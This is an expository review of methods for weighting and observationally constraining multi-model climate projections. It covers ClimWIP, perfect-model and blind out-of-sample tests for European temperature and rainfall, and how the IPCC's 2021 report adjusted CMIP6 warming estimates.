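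Taken literally, model democracy assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible, and scattered around the truth, and that their range matches the real uncertainty. Knutti and colleagues say that strictly none of these assumptions holds. The range could be too wide if some models are plainly unrealistic, or too narrow if all of them leave out the same process, and nobody knows which error is larger.

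The best argument for equal weights is that nobody has shown how to do better. Researchers can easily measure how well a model reproduces today's rainfall, but they find it much harder to say what that implies about its rainfall projection for 2090. Weigel cites several studies that found only a weak relation between how well models simulate the present and what they project. For example, a simplified treatment of clouds might work well now and fail in a warmer climate, and carbon-cycle feedbacks that are small today might become large. The ranking of the models also changes with the region, the variable and the measure of error.

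Calibration further reduces how much a model's past accuracy can tell us about its future accuracy. Greenhouse gases warm the climate and most aerosol pollution cools it. Knutti notes that models match the warming observed so far with different combinations of the two effects. A model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide can therefore match past warming if its aerosols also cool too much. It will then project too much warming for a future with more carbon dioxide and cleaner air, an error that can't be detected from its match to past warming.

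Giving every model equal weight also avoids a political argument, because some people consider it inappropriate for an international assessment to drop models.

### The cost of wrong weights

In seasonal forecasting, weighting models helps only if forecasters know the weights accurately. *Risk of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Liniger and colleagues, 2010) applies this lesson to climate change, using a simple simulation to show that wrong weights can lose more information than the best weights would gain. According to Weigel's later account, the experiment combined two models of known quality using the best, random and worst possible weights, and compared each result with a plain average.

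The two-model formula from Bates and Granger shows that the wrong weights can increase error more than the best weights reduce it. In the earlier example of two models with unrelated errors and standard deviations of 1 and 2, equal weights give an error variance of 1.25. The best weights, 0.80 and 0.20, reduce it by 0.45, to 0.80. If the forecaster mistakes the worse model for the better one and swaps these weights, the variance is 2.60, which is 1.35 higher than with equal weights.

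For any two unbiased models, swapping the best weights adds three times as much error, relative to a plain average, as using them correctly removes. This is because the extra error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, and the swapped weight is twice as far from it as one half is. A forecaster choosing between the best weights and the swapped ones therefore has to pick the better model more than three times in four to beat a plain average. That may be realistic with 40 years of hindcasts, but it is difficult with one past century, which the modellers have already used for tuning.

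Weigel and colleagues add that the danger is greatest when internal variability is high. One reason is that each model run contains its own chance variation, which averaging partly cancels, and equal weights cancel it best. Suppose each run in the example has chance variation with a variance of 4, on top of the model's error. The best weights are then 0.62 and 0.38, which give a variance of 3.08, compared with 3.25 for equal weights. The earlier weights of 0.80 and 0.20 would give 3.52, so a forecaster who knew the quality of both models perfectly but ignored the chance variation would do worse than one who weighted them equally.

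Weigel and colleagues concluded that equal weighting may well be the better and more transparent choice for many applications, though they did not rule out useful weights. They also conceded that giving each model the same weight is not truly equal weighting when many models share code, because a widely copied model then counts several times.

### The reply, and the case of Arctic sea ice

Reto Knutti co-authored one version of that warning, *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (2010). In 2017, he and other colleagues argued that it matters mainly when the weights are unrelated to the quantity being projected and either there are few models or a few get most of the weight. With many models, they said, irrelevant criteria amount to random weights, which should not change the result much.

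The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose the models are equally good and have unrelated errors, and the weights are random, with every possible set equally likely. With two models, replacing equal weights with random ones raises the error variance from 0.50 to 0.67 of a single model's. With 30 models, it raises the variance from 0.03 to 0.06, a much smaller increase in absolute terms, although the variance nearly doubles. This calculation doesn't cover systematically misleading criteria, which can push all the weights in the same wrong direction however many models there are.

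Knutti and colleagues also argued that it is sometimes possible to say which models are adequate for projecting a particular quantity, but not which model is best overall. The same model can therefore have a high weight for one purpose and a low weight for another. They accepted that where nobody knows which observations matter, giving every model equal weight ("model democracy") may be the safest option.

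Their example was Arctic sea ice in September, when it covers the smallest area. Some CMIP models simulate almost no September ice today, while others simulate more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. Forecasters often correct such errors by adding a model's projected change to the observed value, but this fails for sea ice because a model with almost no ice left can't lose much more, however fast the real ice melts.

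The researchers weighted the CMIP3 and CMIP5 runs by how well they matched four features of the Arctic climate: the average September ice extent in 1980–2013, its trend, the map of average temperature in each month, and the year-to-year variability of those temperatures. The past should be informative about the future because melting ice exposes open water, which absorbs more sunlight and causes more melting. A model in which this feedback is strong tends to lose ice quickly in both periods.

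On a medium emissions path, the unweighted models' projections ranged too widely to be conclusive. The weighted models pointed to a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million km² of ice. They also projected up to 2°C more warming over the central Arctic. Weighting by any one of the four features alone gave ice loss that was similar to that in the unweighted models or faster.

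This is a strong case for weights, because a model that has already lost its ice is of little use for predicting when the real ice will disappear. For most quantities, the case is harder to make because the models' faults are less obvious and the link between past and future is less direct.

### How ClimWIP works

Knutti's group developed the scheme into ClimWIP (climate model weighting by independence and performance). *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the global average temperature, using 129 runs of 33 CMIP6 models. Some models had only one run, but another had 50, so the researchers averaged each model's runs before weighting the models.

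The first step is to measure how far each model is from the observed climate of 1980–2014. The observations are the average of two reanalyses, which are global maps made by fitting a weather model to past measurements. Brunner and colleagues compared maps of five features:

- the pattern of average temperature, after removing the global average
- the year-to-year variability of temperature
- the pattern of average air pressure at sea level, again without the global average
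- the year-to-year variability of that pressure
- the trend in temperature

They removed the global averages because being uniformly 1°C too warm today does not make a model project more or less warming. ClimWIP divides each error by its median across the models so that errors in temperature and pressure can be added together. The sum is the model's distance from the observations, D.

The temperature trend counts for half of D, and the other four features count for an eighth each. The trend is the feature most closely related to future warming, but it is also the noisiest, since runs of a single model can differ in their trends about as much as different models do. A model could therefore match the observed trend by luck, and including the other features limits how much weight it would gain from that match.

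The second step measures the distance S between each pair of models, using maps of average temperature and average pressure. Unlike the first step, it keeps the global averages in the maps, because models that share an offset may also share code.

The third step turns the distances into a weight:

w = exp(−(D/sD)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(S/sS)²)).

The sum runs over all the other models, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. The numerator measures accuracy, and it falls from 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly towards zero as D grows. The denominator is roughly the number of versions of the model in the ensemble, including the model itself. It is 1 for a model with no close relatives and 2 for a model with an exact duplicate, which halves that model's weight. The width sD = 0.43 sets how quickly the numerator falls as D grows, and sS = 0.54 sets how close two models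 must be to count as relatives.

Suppose models A and B are near-copies. Each is at a distance D = 0.3 from the observations, and they are only S = 0.1 apart. Model C is less accurate, with D = 0.5, but stands S = 1.5 away from both. The accuracy terms are exp(−(0.3/0.43)²) = 0.61 for A and B and exp(−(0.5/0.43)²) = 0.26 for C. Because A and B are so close, each adds 0.97 to the other's count, giving both a count of 1.97. C's count is 1.00. Dividing and rescaling gives these weights:

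| Model | Equal weights | Accuracy only | Accuracy and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Without model B, A would have a weight of 0.70 and C 0.30. With B included, A and B together have 0.71, so the copy has almost no effect on the balance between the two kinds of model. Suppose A and B project 4.5°C of warming and C projects 3°C. Weighting for accuracy alone gives 4.2°C, and weighting for both accuracy and independence gives 4.1°C, the same as without B.

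### Choosing the two widths

The accuracy width matters more. A very small sD gives nearly all the weight to a few models, while a very large one returns to model democracy. Changing sD does not change how the models rank by accuracy. In the example, A's accuracy term is 2.4 times C's when sD is 0.43 and would be 55 times C's if sD were 0.20.

Brunner and colleagues chose sD by treating each model's output in turn as if it were the observations. They weighted the other models against it and checked whether its future warming fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their weighted projections. That range should contain the outcome 80% of the time, so they picked the smallest sD, and so the strongest weighting, that reached 80%. They did this for two emissions paths and two future periods, found values from 0.35 to 0.58, and used the average.

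This rule checks coverage. Choosing sD to give the best central estimate instead would usually favor a smaller value and an overconfident range, as Knutti and colleagues found for sea ice. They used a similar rule, with a 90% range, and arrived at 0.37. But some of their stand-ins were very similar to models being weighted, which made prediction look too easy. When they kept only one model per institution, the rule gave 0.57, and the projected ranges became about 20% wider. They thought this might be too cautious, and said there is no objective way to choose the value.

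Independence weighting treats all models equally if the independence width, sS, is either tiny, so that no two models count as relatives, or huge, so that all of them do. Brunner and colleagues set sS using repeated runs of the same model, which differ only by internal variability, so any two of them must count as close. This method needs no observations of the real climate.

### Does the method recognize relatives?

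ClimWIP estimates independence from the models' output, but for averaging it matters whether their errors are related. Knutti and colleagues point out that two separately built models might resemble each other because both are close to reality, and the formula would reduce their weights for it. They considered this risk small in their data because models were typically much further from the observations than duplicates were from each other.

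Brunner and colleagues made two checks. First, they sorted the CMIP6 models into a family tree using only the two maps, and models with shared parts or a common origin always ended up together. Second, they added one run of a model to the ensemble as though it were a new model and looked at how the weights changed. For the Japanese model MIROC6, which has no close relatives, the weight fell by almost half and no other weight changed. For the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the weight fell by only about 20%, which is roughly what the formula gives for a model that already has the equivalent of three close relatives. The weights of several other models also fell, and all but one of those models shared parts with MPI-ESM1-2-HR or had similar ones.

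Weighting for accuracy and weighting for independence can also offset each other. Sanderson and colleagues used a similar formula for the United States' fourth National Climate Assessment, which needed a single set of weights for many quantities. They compared models with observations of 12 features over the United States and most of Canada. The weights changed the projections only moderately, partly because the more accurate models tended to be less distinctive, so they gained weight for accuracy but lost it for lack of independence.

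### Testing weights on model worlds

Researchers can also use the procedure for choosing sD to test the finished method. In a perfect-model test, they treat one model's output, called pseudo-observations, as if it were the real world. They use its past to weight the other models, then score the weighted projection against its future, which is already known. Repeating this with many models lets them test the method against many outcomes instead of the single one the real world provides.

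Brunner and colleagues took their pseudo-observations from 27 CMIP5 models, none of which had been used to set sD. For each model, they removed any direct descendants from the CMIP6 ensemble. Weighting improved the CRPS by a median of 12% to 22% over the unweighted models, depending on the emissions path and the period. In about 15% of cases, it made the projection worse, by up to about 25%.

Under high emissions, weighting failed worst when MIROC-ESM, an older Japanese model, was treated as the truth. Its climate in 1980–2014 resembled that of CMIP6 models that project less warming, so weighting lowered the projection, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average. Nothing in its past climate revealed the error, and weighting could fail in the same way for the real climate. In some other tests, such as the one that treated the French model IPSL-CM5A-LR as the truth, weighting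 improved the projection on one emissions path and worsened it on the other.

CMIP5 models generally warm less than CMIP6 models, so any method that shifts CMIP6 projections downward could look good in this test. But the researchers also ran the test within CMIP6, where there is no such difference between generations, by leaving out one model at a time. The median improvement was larger there, reaching 25% for the middle of the century in some versions.

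Two other limits are harder to remove. The largest improvements often came from pseudo-observations far from the model average, because a model that simulates an unusual past tends to simulate an unusual future. Modellers tune their models to the real climate, so the real climate probably lies closer to the average, and weighting may help less than the test suggests. The test also can't detect an error that all the models share. If every model misrepresents the same kind of cloud, the link between past and future could hold in all 27 models but not in the real climate. Knutti and colleagues fairly describe passing perfect-model tests as necessary, but passing doesn't prove that the weighting will work for the real climate.

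### Less warming, and a lower upper limit

Using real observations, Brunner and colleagues projected 3.7°C of warming under high emissions, against 4.1°C without weights. These figures are for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, so they exclude warming before that baseline. The likely range, meaning the central 66%, was 3.1 to 4.6°C, 13% narrower than without weights. The central 90% range narrowed by 30%. Under strong cuts in emissions, weighting lowered the average by only 0.1°C, to 1.0°C, with a likely range of 0.7 to 1.4°C.

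Most of the change is at the upper end, because the models that warm the most received less weight. A model's transient climate response is its warming at the time when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Every model with a response above 2.5°C received less than an equal share of the weight, and four of the five lowest-weighted models were in this group. The American model GFDL-ESM4 received the highest weight, about 0.13, which is roughly four times an equal share of 0.03. The three lowest weights were about 0.001, so those models had practically no influence. Independence mattered less than accuracy. It changed the weight of most models by less than half, although it more than doubled the weight of MIROC6.

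How much to trust the lower figure depends largely on the temperature trend. To check the effect of internal variability, Brunner and colleagues recalculated the weights 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run from each model. The results hardly changed. This tests the effect of chance on the models' trends, but not on the observed trend. If chance slowed the observed warming between 1980 and 2014, the weights penalize the high-warming models too heavily, and resampling the models would not reveal it.

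Other evidence makes this less worrying. Weighting reduced the likely range of the transient response from 1.6–2.5°C to 1.6–2.2°C, and Brunner and colleagues note that an earlier assessment, which combined several lines of evidence, had arrived at 1.5–2.2°C. *ClimateBench v2.0* notes that the IPCC's 2021 report also used observations to narrow its range for global temperature. Global temperature is easier to constrain than regional climate, though, because internal variability affects it much less. *ClimateBench v2.0* says that reliable constraints are still hard to find for rainfall, winds and extremes. A blind test of five methods on European temperature and rainfall gives a better idea of how such methods perform for a region.

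### Scoring each model or scoring the average

ClimWIP scores each model separately and then corrects for similarities between them. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, call this individual performance weighting. The alternative, ensemble performance weighting, uses the weights that bring the models' combined average closest to the observations. Bates and Granger's formula and the superensemble of Krishnamurti and colleagues are of this second type, because they minimize the error of the combination.

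Grusdt and colleagues showed the difference between individual and ensemble weighting with two artificial models of global temperature. Model 1 was perfect in the Eastern Hemisphere and had random errors in the Western, and model 2 had the same errors with the hemispheres reversed. The models were equally accurate, and the best combination gave each a weight of 1/2. The researchers then added copies of model 2. With individual weighting and no correction for independence, every copy received the same weight as model 1, whose weight fell to 1/11 once there were ten copies. With ensemble weighting, model 1 kept its weight of 1/2 and the copies shared the rest. The pattern was similar with the output of two real CMIP6 models.

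This happens because adding a copy of a model doesn't make any new weighted average possible. Giving model 2 a weight of 0.5 produces the same map as splitting that weight between two copies of it, so the observations determine only the copies' total weight. Grusdt and colleagues conclude that ensemble weighting arguably makes separate independence weights obsolete.

Their experiments support this for exact copies and plentiful data. The Bayesian method they use starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each set of weights before seeing the observations, and then updates it. Their priors treat all the models alike, so with one copy of model 1 and ten of model 2, the copies of model 2 start with an expected total weight of 10/11. In the experiments, a full map of global temperature was enough to override this initial advantage. If the observations amounted to a single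 number, much of the advantage would remain, and there would still be a reason to correct for copies.

Ensemble weighting also tends to produce a range that is too narrow. The range comes from many plausible sets of weights, each giving one weighted average, and these averages vary less than the models themselves. How much less depends on the prior. Grusdt and colleagues used a family of priors with a parameter, α, that controls how uneven the weights are likely to be. Before any observations are included, the standard deviation of the weighted averages is that of the N models divided by √(Nα + 1). For their 38 CMIP6 models, this is 16% of the models' standard deviation when α = 1, which makes every set of weights equally plausible, and 71% when α = 1/38, which allows one model to dominate.

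With 38 models, α = 1 is less neutral than it sounds, because nearly all the sets of weights it allows give averages close to the unweighted average. When Grusdt and colleagues used it to project warming to 2100, the range was extremely narrow and almost the same before and after they included the observations. They recommend α = 1/N. Even with that value, the 90% range of the unweighted models was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range from the prior alone, so averaging had removed about a quarter of the uncertainty before the observations had any effect.

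For that projection they weighted the models by how closely their equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, matched an independent estimate of about 3°C. This lowered the projected warming, as ClimWIP had. The weights barely changed the typical error in annual temperature from 1950 to 2014, which was 0.580°C with them and 0.582°C without. This is not surprising, since sensitivity has less influence on past warming than on warming over a century, but it means that the historical record can't be used to confirm the weights.

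Grusdt and colleagues ask anyone who uses ensemble weighting to publish the projection from the prior next to the final one, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from observations. ClimWIP avoids this problem because its range is the weighted spread of the models' own projections, much as in a linear pool. Its range can still be too narrow if a few models get most of the weight or all the models share an error.

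## European temperature and rainfall: a blind test of five methods

Planners usually need projections for a region rather than the whole globe. Several European research groups have developed ways to adjust regional projections to fit past observations, which climate scientists call constraining them. Some of these methods weight the models and others rescale their output. In *Comparing Methods to Constrain Future European Climate Projections Using a Consistent Framework*, Brunner, McSweeney and colleagues (2020) compared eight methods, most of which constrain projections in this way. They asked how much European summers would change between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060 under high emissions.

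The methods agreed most closely on median warming, with estimates of 2.2 to 2.4°C for Central Europe and 1.6 to 2.3°C for Northern Europe. They agreed less on rainfall and on the upper and lower limits of warming, which could differ by more than 1°C. Median estimates for Mediterranean summers ranged from 10% to 25% less rain. Different starting models explained only part of the disagreement. When four of the methods used the same 29 model runs, one lowered the projected warming of Northern Europe, one raised it and two barely changed it. Each of the four had a defensible physical argument behind it, so the researchers called for a shared test of skill.

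In *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) tested five methods blind on 125 runs of CMIP6 models. They removed the models' names, numbered the runs at random and cut them off at 2014. Five groups then treated each run as if it were the real climate record since 1860, and used it to constrain projections from the older CMIP5 models of summer and winter temperature and rainfall for 2041–2060 in Northern Europe, Central Europe and the Mediterranean. Nobody released the rest of the runs until every group had finished. The blinding depended partly on trust, because O'Reilly helped to prepare the data and also helped to apply the methods.

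### Weighting models or rescaling their signal

| Method | Starting point | How it uses the past |
|---|---|---|
| A: REA | CMIP5 models | Weights models by their match to the present climate and their closeness to the average projection |
| B: CALL | Many runs of one American model | Rescales the average change and the spread of the runs |
| C: ClimWIP | CMIP5 models | Weights models by accuracy on seven features and by independence |
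| D: KCC | CMIP5 models | Updates the models' range of warming in light of the past trend |
| E: ASK | CMIP5 models | Rescales the models' average change |

The two weighting methods, REA and ClimWIP, treat unusual models in opposite ways. REA assumes the models scatter around the truth, so it gives less weight to a model whose projection is far from the average. ClimWIP gives less weight to models that resemble one another. Neither method can project more warming than the most sensitive model it combines.

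Rescaling has no such limit. If the models simulated an average of 1.0°C of past warming and the observed warming was 1.2°C, the simplest form of ASK multiplies the projected warming by 1.2, so a projection of 2.5°C becomes 3.0°C. For temperature, the group estimated a separate factor for greenhouse gases. CALL separates the changes linked to atmospheric circulation from the rest, then rescales a single model.

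KCC uses Bayes' rule to adjust the models' projections to observed warming. Suppose the models' past warming averages 1.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, their future warming averages 2.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Observed warming is 1.3°C, with an error from internal variability that has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The method raises the projection to 2.28°C and reduces its standard deviation to 0.37°C. If the error's standard deviation were 0.6°C instead, the projection would rise only to 2.08°C and its standard deviation would fall only to 0.47°C.

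### A harder test than leaving out one model

A perfect-model test that leaves out one model at a time can hardly reveal serious overconfidence, because the model standing in for reality comes from the same collection as the others. In O'Reilly's test, the CMIP6 models standing in for reality represented clouds and aerosols differently from the CMIP5 models, and their simulations used slightly different histories of outside influences on the climate. Some also warmed more than any CMIP5 model, so no weighting of CMIP5 models could have reproduced their future. O'Reilly's test is more realistic because the real climate may also differ from all the CMIP5 models.

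### Temperature improved and rainfall did not

The table compares each method's constrained projections with its own unconstrained ones, using the CRPS.

| | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Generally better, except for B in the Mediterranean | No real improvement; E worse in Central Europe and the Mediterranean |
| Winter | Modestly better, most clearly in the Mediterranean; A worse in all three regions and E worse in Northern Europe | No real improvement and often worse, especially in Northern Europe |

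For summer temperature, the methods that did not help mostly did little harm. A and C, for example, barely changed the typical error in Central Europe. The gains from D and E came almost entirely from better central estimates. B also improved the spread in Northern and Central Europe.

Most of the summer temperature ranges were still too narrow. O'Reilly and colleagues checked this by dividing the spread of the projections by the typical error of their central estimate. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. Constraining brought the ratio closer to 1 for some methods, but it made Method A's projections more overconfident in Northern and Central Europe.

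The test is better evidence that constraining summer temperature projections helps than that any one method beats another, because the methods started from different models. B used one model, while E used nine for temperature. Methods with more accurate unconstrained projections tended to have more accurate constrained ones. Scoring each method by its improvement over its own unconstrained projections doesn't fully solve this problem, since less accurate projections leave more room to improve.

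### Why rainfall is harder

O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the strength of the climate signal relative to internal variability. European summer warming since the 19th century is already large compared with this variability. Winter temperatures vary more, and the signal in regional rainfall is much weaker. In the KCC example, raising the error from 0.2 to 0.6°C removed most of the adjustment because the past was then a poor guide to the model's true response.

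KCC at least adjusts the projection less when the record is noisy. A method that doesn't account for the noise can make the projection worse. The researchers note that earlier versions of ASK gave overconfident results when the signal was weak, which fits its poor performance on summer rainfall. Across the 125 runs, the constrained temperature projections were usually positively correlated with the actual future changes. For rainfall, the correlations were generally lower, and some were negative.

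The other reason is atmospheric circulation, the large-scale pattern of winds and pressure that steers storms. It strongly influences European rainfall from decade to decade, and several modelling studies attribute future Mediterranean drying to changes in it. None of the five methods was designed to constrain such changes, and some used no information about circulation. O'Reilly and colleagues were puzzled that the methods could not use drying trends like the observed one, and they left the question open.

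### Combining the five methods

The researchers also pooled the five methods with equal weight, drawing 5,000 values from each projection. The pool had the best average rank across the three regions for both summer and winter temperature. No single method improved on its own starting point by significantly more than the pool did, although the pool was not the most accurate in every region. Part of its advantage came from the starting models, because the pool of unconstrained projections was already fairly accurate.

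The methods used different features of the past, and the correlations between their central projections were mostly below 0.7, so some of their errors cancelled. Pooling also widened the range, as it does for overconfident seasonal forecasts. If a projection is reliable, about 1% of outcomes should fall above its 99th percentile and about 1% below its first. For each individual method, outcomes fell outside these limits far more often, especially on the warm side, but for the pool the rates were close to 1% in almost all cases. For very warm summers, much of the improvement came from methods B and E, which can rescale the warming beyond the range of their models.

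In the Mediterranean, B's poor summer projections barely affected the pool's average error but made its range much too wide. For summer temperature in Central Europe, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that a user who cares most about accuracy might choose B or D alone, while one worried about extreme outcomes might prefer the pool. For winter rainfall in Northern Europe, even the pool did worse after constraining, so combining the methods could not make up for the lack of useful information.

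### From model runs to the real Europe

Some CMIP6 models are direct descendants of CMIP5 models, and the test did not exclude these relatives. The researchers estimate that this changes ClimWIP's typical score by only a few percentage points. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast statistical imitation of climate models, treats related models more strictly. Its developers sorted 32 CMIP6 models into 13 families by the first four characters of their names, then withheld whole families to test the method. They note that even this test measures how well the method predicts another family of models, not the real world.

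The 125 runs also provide fewer than 125 independent tests. CMIP6 has far fewer than 125 models, so many of the runs must repeat the same model with different chance variation. The confidence intervals treat the runs as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

A bigger concern is that 87 of the 125 runs came from models whose climate sensitivity was outside the CMIP5 range (above it, according to the paper), as the supplement by O'Reilly and colleagues reports. Constraining helped these runs much more than the other 38, whose futures were already closer to the unconstrained projections. Most of the overconfidence also came from the high-sensitivity models.

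When the groups used real observations, the summer temperature projections changed modestly, and less than they had for many of the CMIP6 runs. The pooled median warming was just under 2°C for Northern Europe, with a 90% range from below 1°C to about 3°C, and over 2°C for the other two regions. The observed record is evidently closer to the CMIP5-era projections than many of the CMIP6 runs are, so the benefit for real-world projections of Europe is probably nearer to the smaller gain in the 38 less sensitive runs.

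Like other perfect-model tests, this one does not detect errors that all the models share. For example, almost all current models fail to reproduce the recent lack of warming in the eastern Pacific, a pattern that may be holding back feedbacks that could later strengthen global warming.

### Summers in China and newer work on rainfall

A test on China gives more direct evidence about which features of the past matter. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *What Aspect of Model Performance is the Most Relevant*, used ClimWIP's formula to weight CMIP6 models for summer temperature. They used 118 runs from three CMIP6 models as stand-ins for reality, one model each with high, medium and low climate sensitivity.

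Weighting the models by their average past climate did not significantly improve the projections, but weighting them by their warming trend over China in 1971–2014 generally did. The trend at single grid points was too noisy to help much, and the global trend improved the projections for only some parts of the country. When the most sensitive model was treated as reality, the unweighted projection was 1.34°C too cool, and weighting by the regional trend reduced this error only to about 1.1°C. When the middle model was treated as reality, the unweighted central estimate already had almost no error.

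With real observations, the weights left the median almost unchanged at 2.3°C and narrowed the 90% range by 38%, to 1.67–2.9°C. Li and colleagues express high confidence in this reduction. However, the full width of the range is only slightly larger than the error that remained in the test with the most sensitive model, so their confidence depends on the real climate being less extreme than that model, as the observed trend suggests it is.

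The Chinese results may also help explain the European ones. KCC, which relies on the past warming trend, had the best average rank of the five single methods for typical error in summer temperature. REA relies on the present climate, and the trend is only one of ClimWIP's seven features. But the European methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the explanation.

A good match to past rainfall is similarly weak evidence about future rainfall. *Refined climatologies of future precipitation over High Mountain Asia* (2025) reports large improvements over equal weights for 1976–2005, but the researchers had fitted the weights to 1951–2005, which includes those years. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, instead weighted models by their past global temperature. This reduced errors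 in future regional temperature across most of the world, but reduced errors in regional rainfall only in some places.

In *Constraining uncertainty in projected precipitation over land with causal discovery*, Debeire, Bock and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing information about circulation. They identified 60 patterns of air pressure and estimated which patterns influenced others over the following 20 days, in 23 CMIP6 models and in reanalyses of the real atmosphere. Models that closely reproduced the links found in the reanalyses tended to project mid-range changes in rainfall. Giving these models more weight narrowed the 90% range for rainfall over the world's land in 2081–2100 by 10% to 16%, with little change in the average.

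Some of that narrowing may come from how they set the strength of the weights. Their perfect-model test required an 80% range to contain only 70% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, a range that contains 70% of outcomes is 19% narrower than one that contains 80%, so the looser standard alone could account for the reduction.

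## The IPCC's 2021 warming estimates and the models that warm too much

In the European test, past observations improved projections of temperature but not of rainfall. The IPCC made a similar distinction in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021, using measurements and other evidence to adjust the models' projections of global warming but keeping the models' own range for most other quantities. The adjustment mattered because several CMIP6 models respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than other evidence supports.

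### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists use two measures of how strongly the climate, or a model of it, responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide. The equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming, and the transient climate response is the warming at the end of a gradual doubling over about 70 years. The transient response is smaller because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat at that point.

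The IPCC put the equilibrium sensitivity at 3°C, with a 90% range of 2 to 5°C, and the transient response at 1.8°C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. It based these estimates on the physics of individual processes, measured warming, ancient climates and emergent constraints, which are relationships across models between a quantity that can be measured and one that can't. It did not count the models' own sensitivities as evidence.

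Some CMIP6 models fall outside these ranges. At least four models in the ClimWIP study had a transient response above 2.5°C. *ClimateBench v2.0* cites some evidence that models with an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C or below 2°C simulate ancient climates in ways that conflict with the physical traces those climates left.

The hot models only partly explain why the CMIP6 average is higher than CMIP5's. In *Future Global Climate*, the IPCC report's chapter on projections, Lee, Marotzke and colleagues attribute about half of the extra warming to higher sensitivity and the other half to stronger heating in emissions paths that are nominally the same. On the highest path, the top of the models' range rose by about 20% while the bottom hardly changed.

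### How the IPCC combined its evidence

In its 2013 report, the IPCC took one run from each model and found the central 90% range. It gave this range a probability of only 66%, which it calls "likely", to allow for sources of error that the spread of the models leaves out. In 2021, for the first time, the IPCC explicitly based its warming estimate on several kinds of evidence.

Half of the estimate came from three published methods that adjust CMIP6 projections to fit measured warming. One weights the models by their match to observations and their independence, and another uses the relationship across models between warming since about 1970 and future warming. The third is KCC, the Bayesian method from the European test. The IPCC averaged the three methods' 5th percentiles, then did the same for the 50th and 95th, which is called quantile averaging.

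The other half came from an emulator, a very simple climate model with one layer for the surface and one for the deep ocean. The IPCC set it up to match the assessed sensitivities. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4.0 watts of heating per square metre. If 3°C of warming restores the balance, the planet must lose an extra 4.0/3 = 1.33 watts for each degree. At the transient response of 1.8°C it loses 2.4 watts, and the remaining 1.6 watts, or 0.89 watts per degree, flow into the deep ocean. These two rates and the heating on each emissions path determine the central projection. The upper limit uses a long-term warming of 5°C and a transient response of 2.4°C, and the lower limit uses 2°C and 1.2°C.

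Finally, the IPCC averaged the percentiles of the two halves, so the emulator counted for half of the result and each of the three adjusted projections for one sixth. The table compares the result with the raw CMIP6 average for 2081–2100, in °C, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Emissions path | Raw, above 1995–2014 | Assessed, above 1995–2014 | Raw, above 1850–1900 | Assessed, above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
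| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 1.2 (0.6–2.0) | 0.9 (0.5–1.5) | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| Medium (SSP2-4.5) | 2.0 (1.4–3.0) | 1.8 (1.2–2.6) | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.1 (2.2–4.7) | 2.8 (2.0–3.7) | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| Highest (SSP5-8.5) | 4.0 (2.7–5.7) | 3.5 (2.4–4.8) | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The two baselines, the late 19th century and 1995–2014, differ by the warming between them, which was 0.85°C in measurements and 0.82°C in the average model. On the highest emissions path, the assessed warming since the late 19th century is 0.4°C below the raw model average. The assessment lowers the upper limit by 0.8°C but the lower limit by only 0.3°C. Its estimate of 3.5°C above 1995–2014 is close to the 3.7°C from ClimWIP, which was not one of the three results averaged for the assessment.

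The change is larger than the table shows. Under the 2013 convention, the IPCC would have called the raw range of 3.6 to 6.5°C only "likely". For a normal distribution, that implies a 90% range about 5.0°C wide, compared with 2.4°C for the assessed range.

Lee and colleagues express high confidence in the result because the different approaches agree. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because measured warming contributes directly to the adjusted projections and indirectly to the other half of the result, through the assessed sensitivities.

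The IPCC described the hotter outcomes as very unlikely but did not rule them out, and it presented them separately as "high-warming storylines". In such a storyline, warming on the low path rises well above 2°C instead of staying below it. For some of its maps, the IPCC scaled the models' average pattern of warming to the assessed global figure, then showed how much more each region would warm in a hotter storyline.

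### Why other quantities kept the models' range

Lee and colleagues write that "no universal, robust method for weighting a multi-model projection ensemble is available", and that the assessment must therefore include expert judgement. By default, they followed the 2013 convention of treating the range projected by the central 90% of models as the "likely" range. On the highest emissions path, for example, that range is 0.9% to 12.9% more rainfall over land.

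The IPCC could constrain its projections of global temperature because it had a measured trend, independent evidence on sensitivity and simple physics connecting the two to future warming. The assessed warming also helps constrain quantities that change in step with global temperature, such as September sea ice and many extremes. Rainfall over land, atmospheric circulation and the strength of El Niño follow global temperature less closely, and Lee and colleagues had no robust evidence to constrain them. The likely range for rainfall therefore still includes models whose warming the same chapter considers very unlikely.

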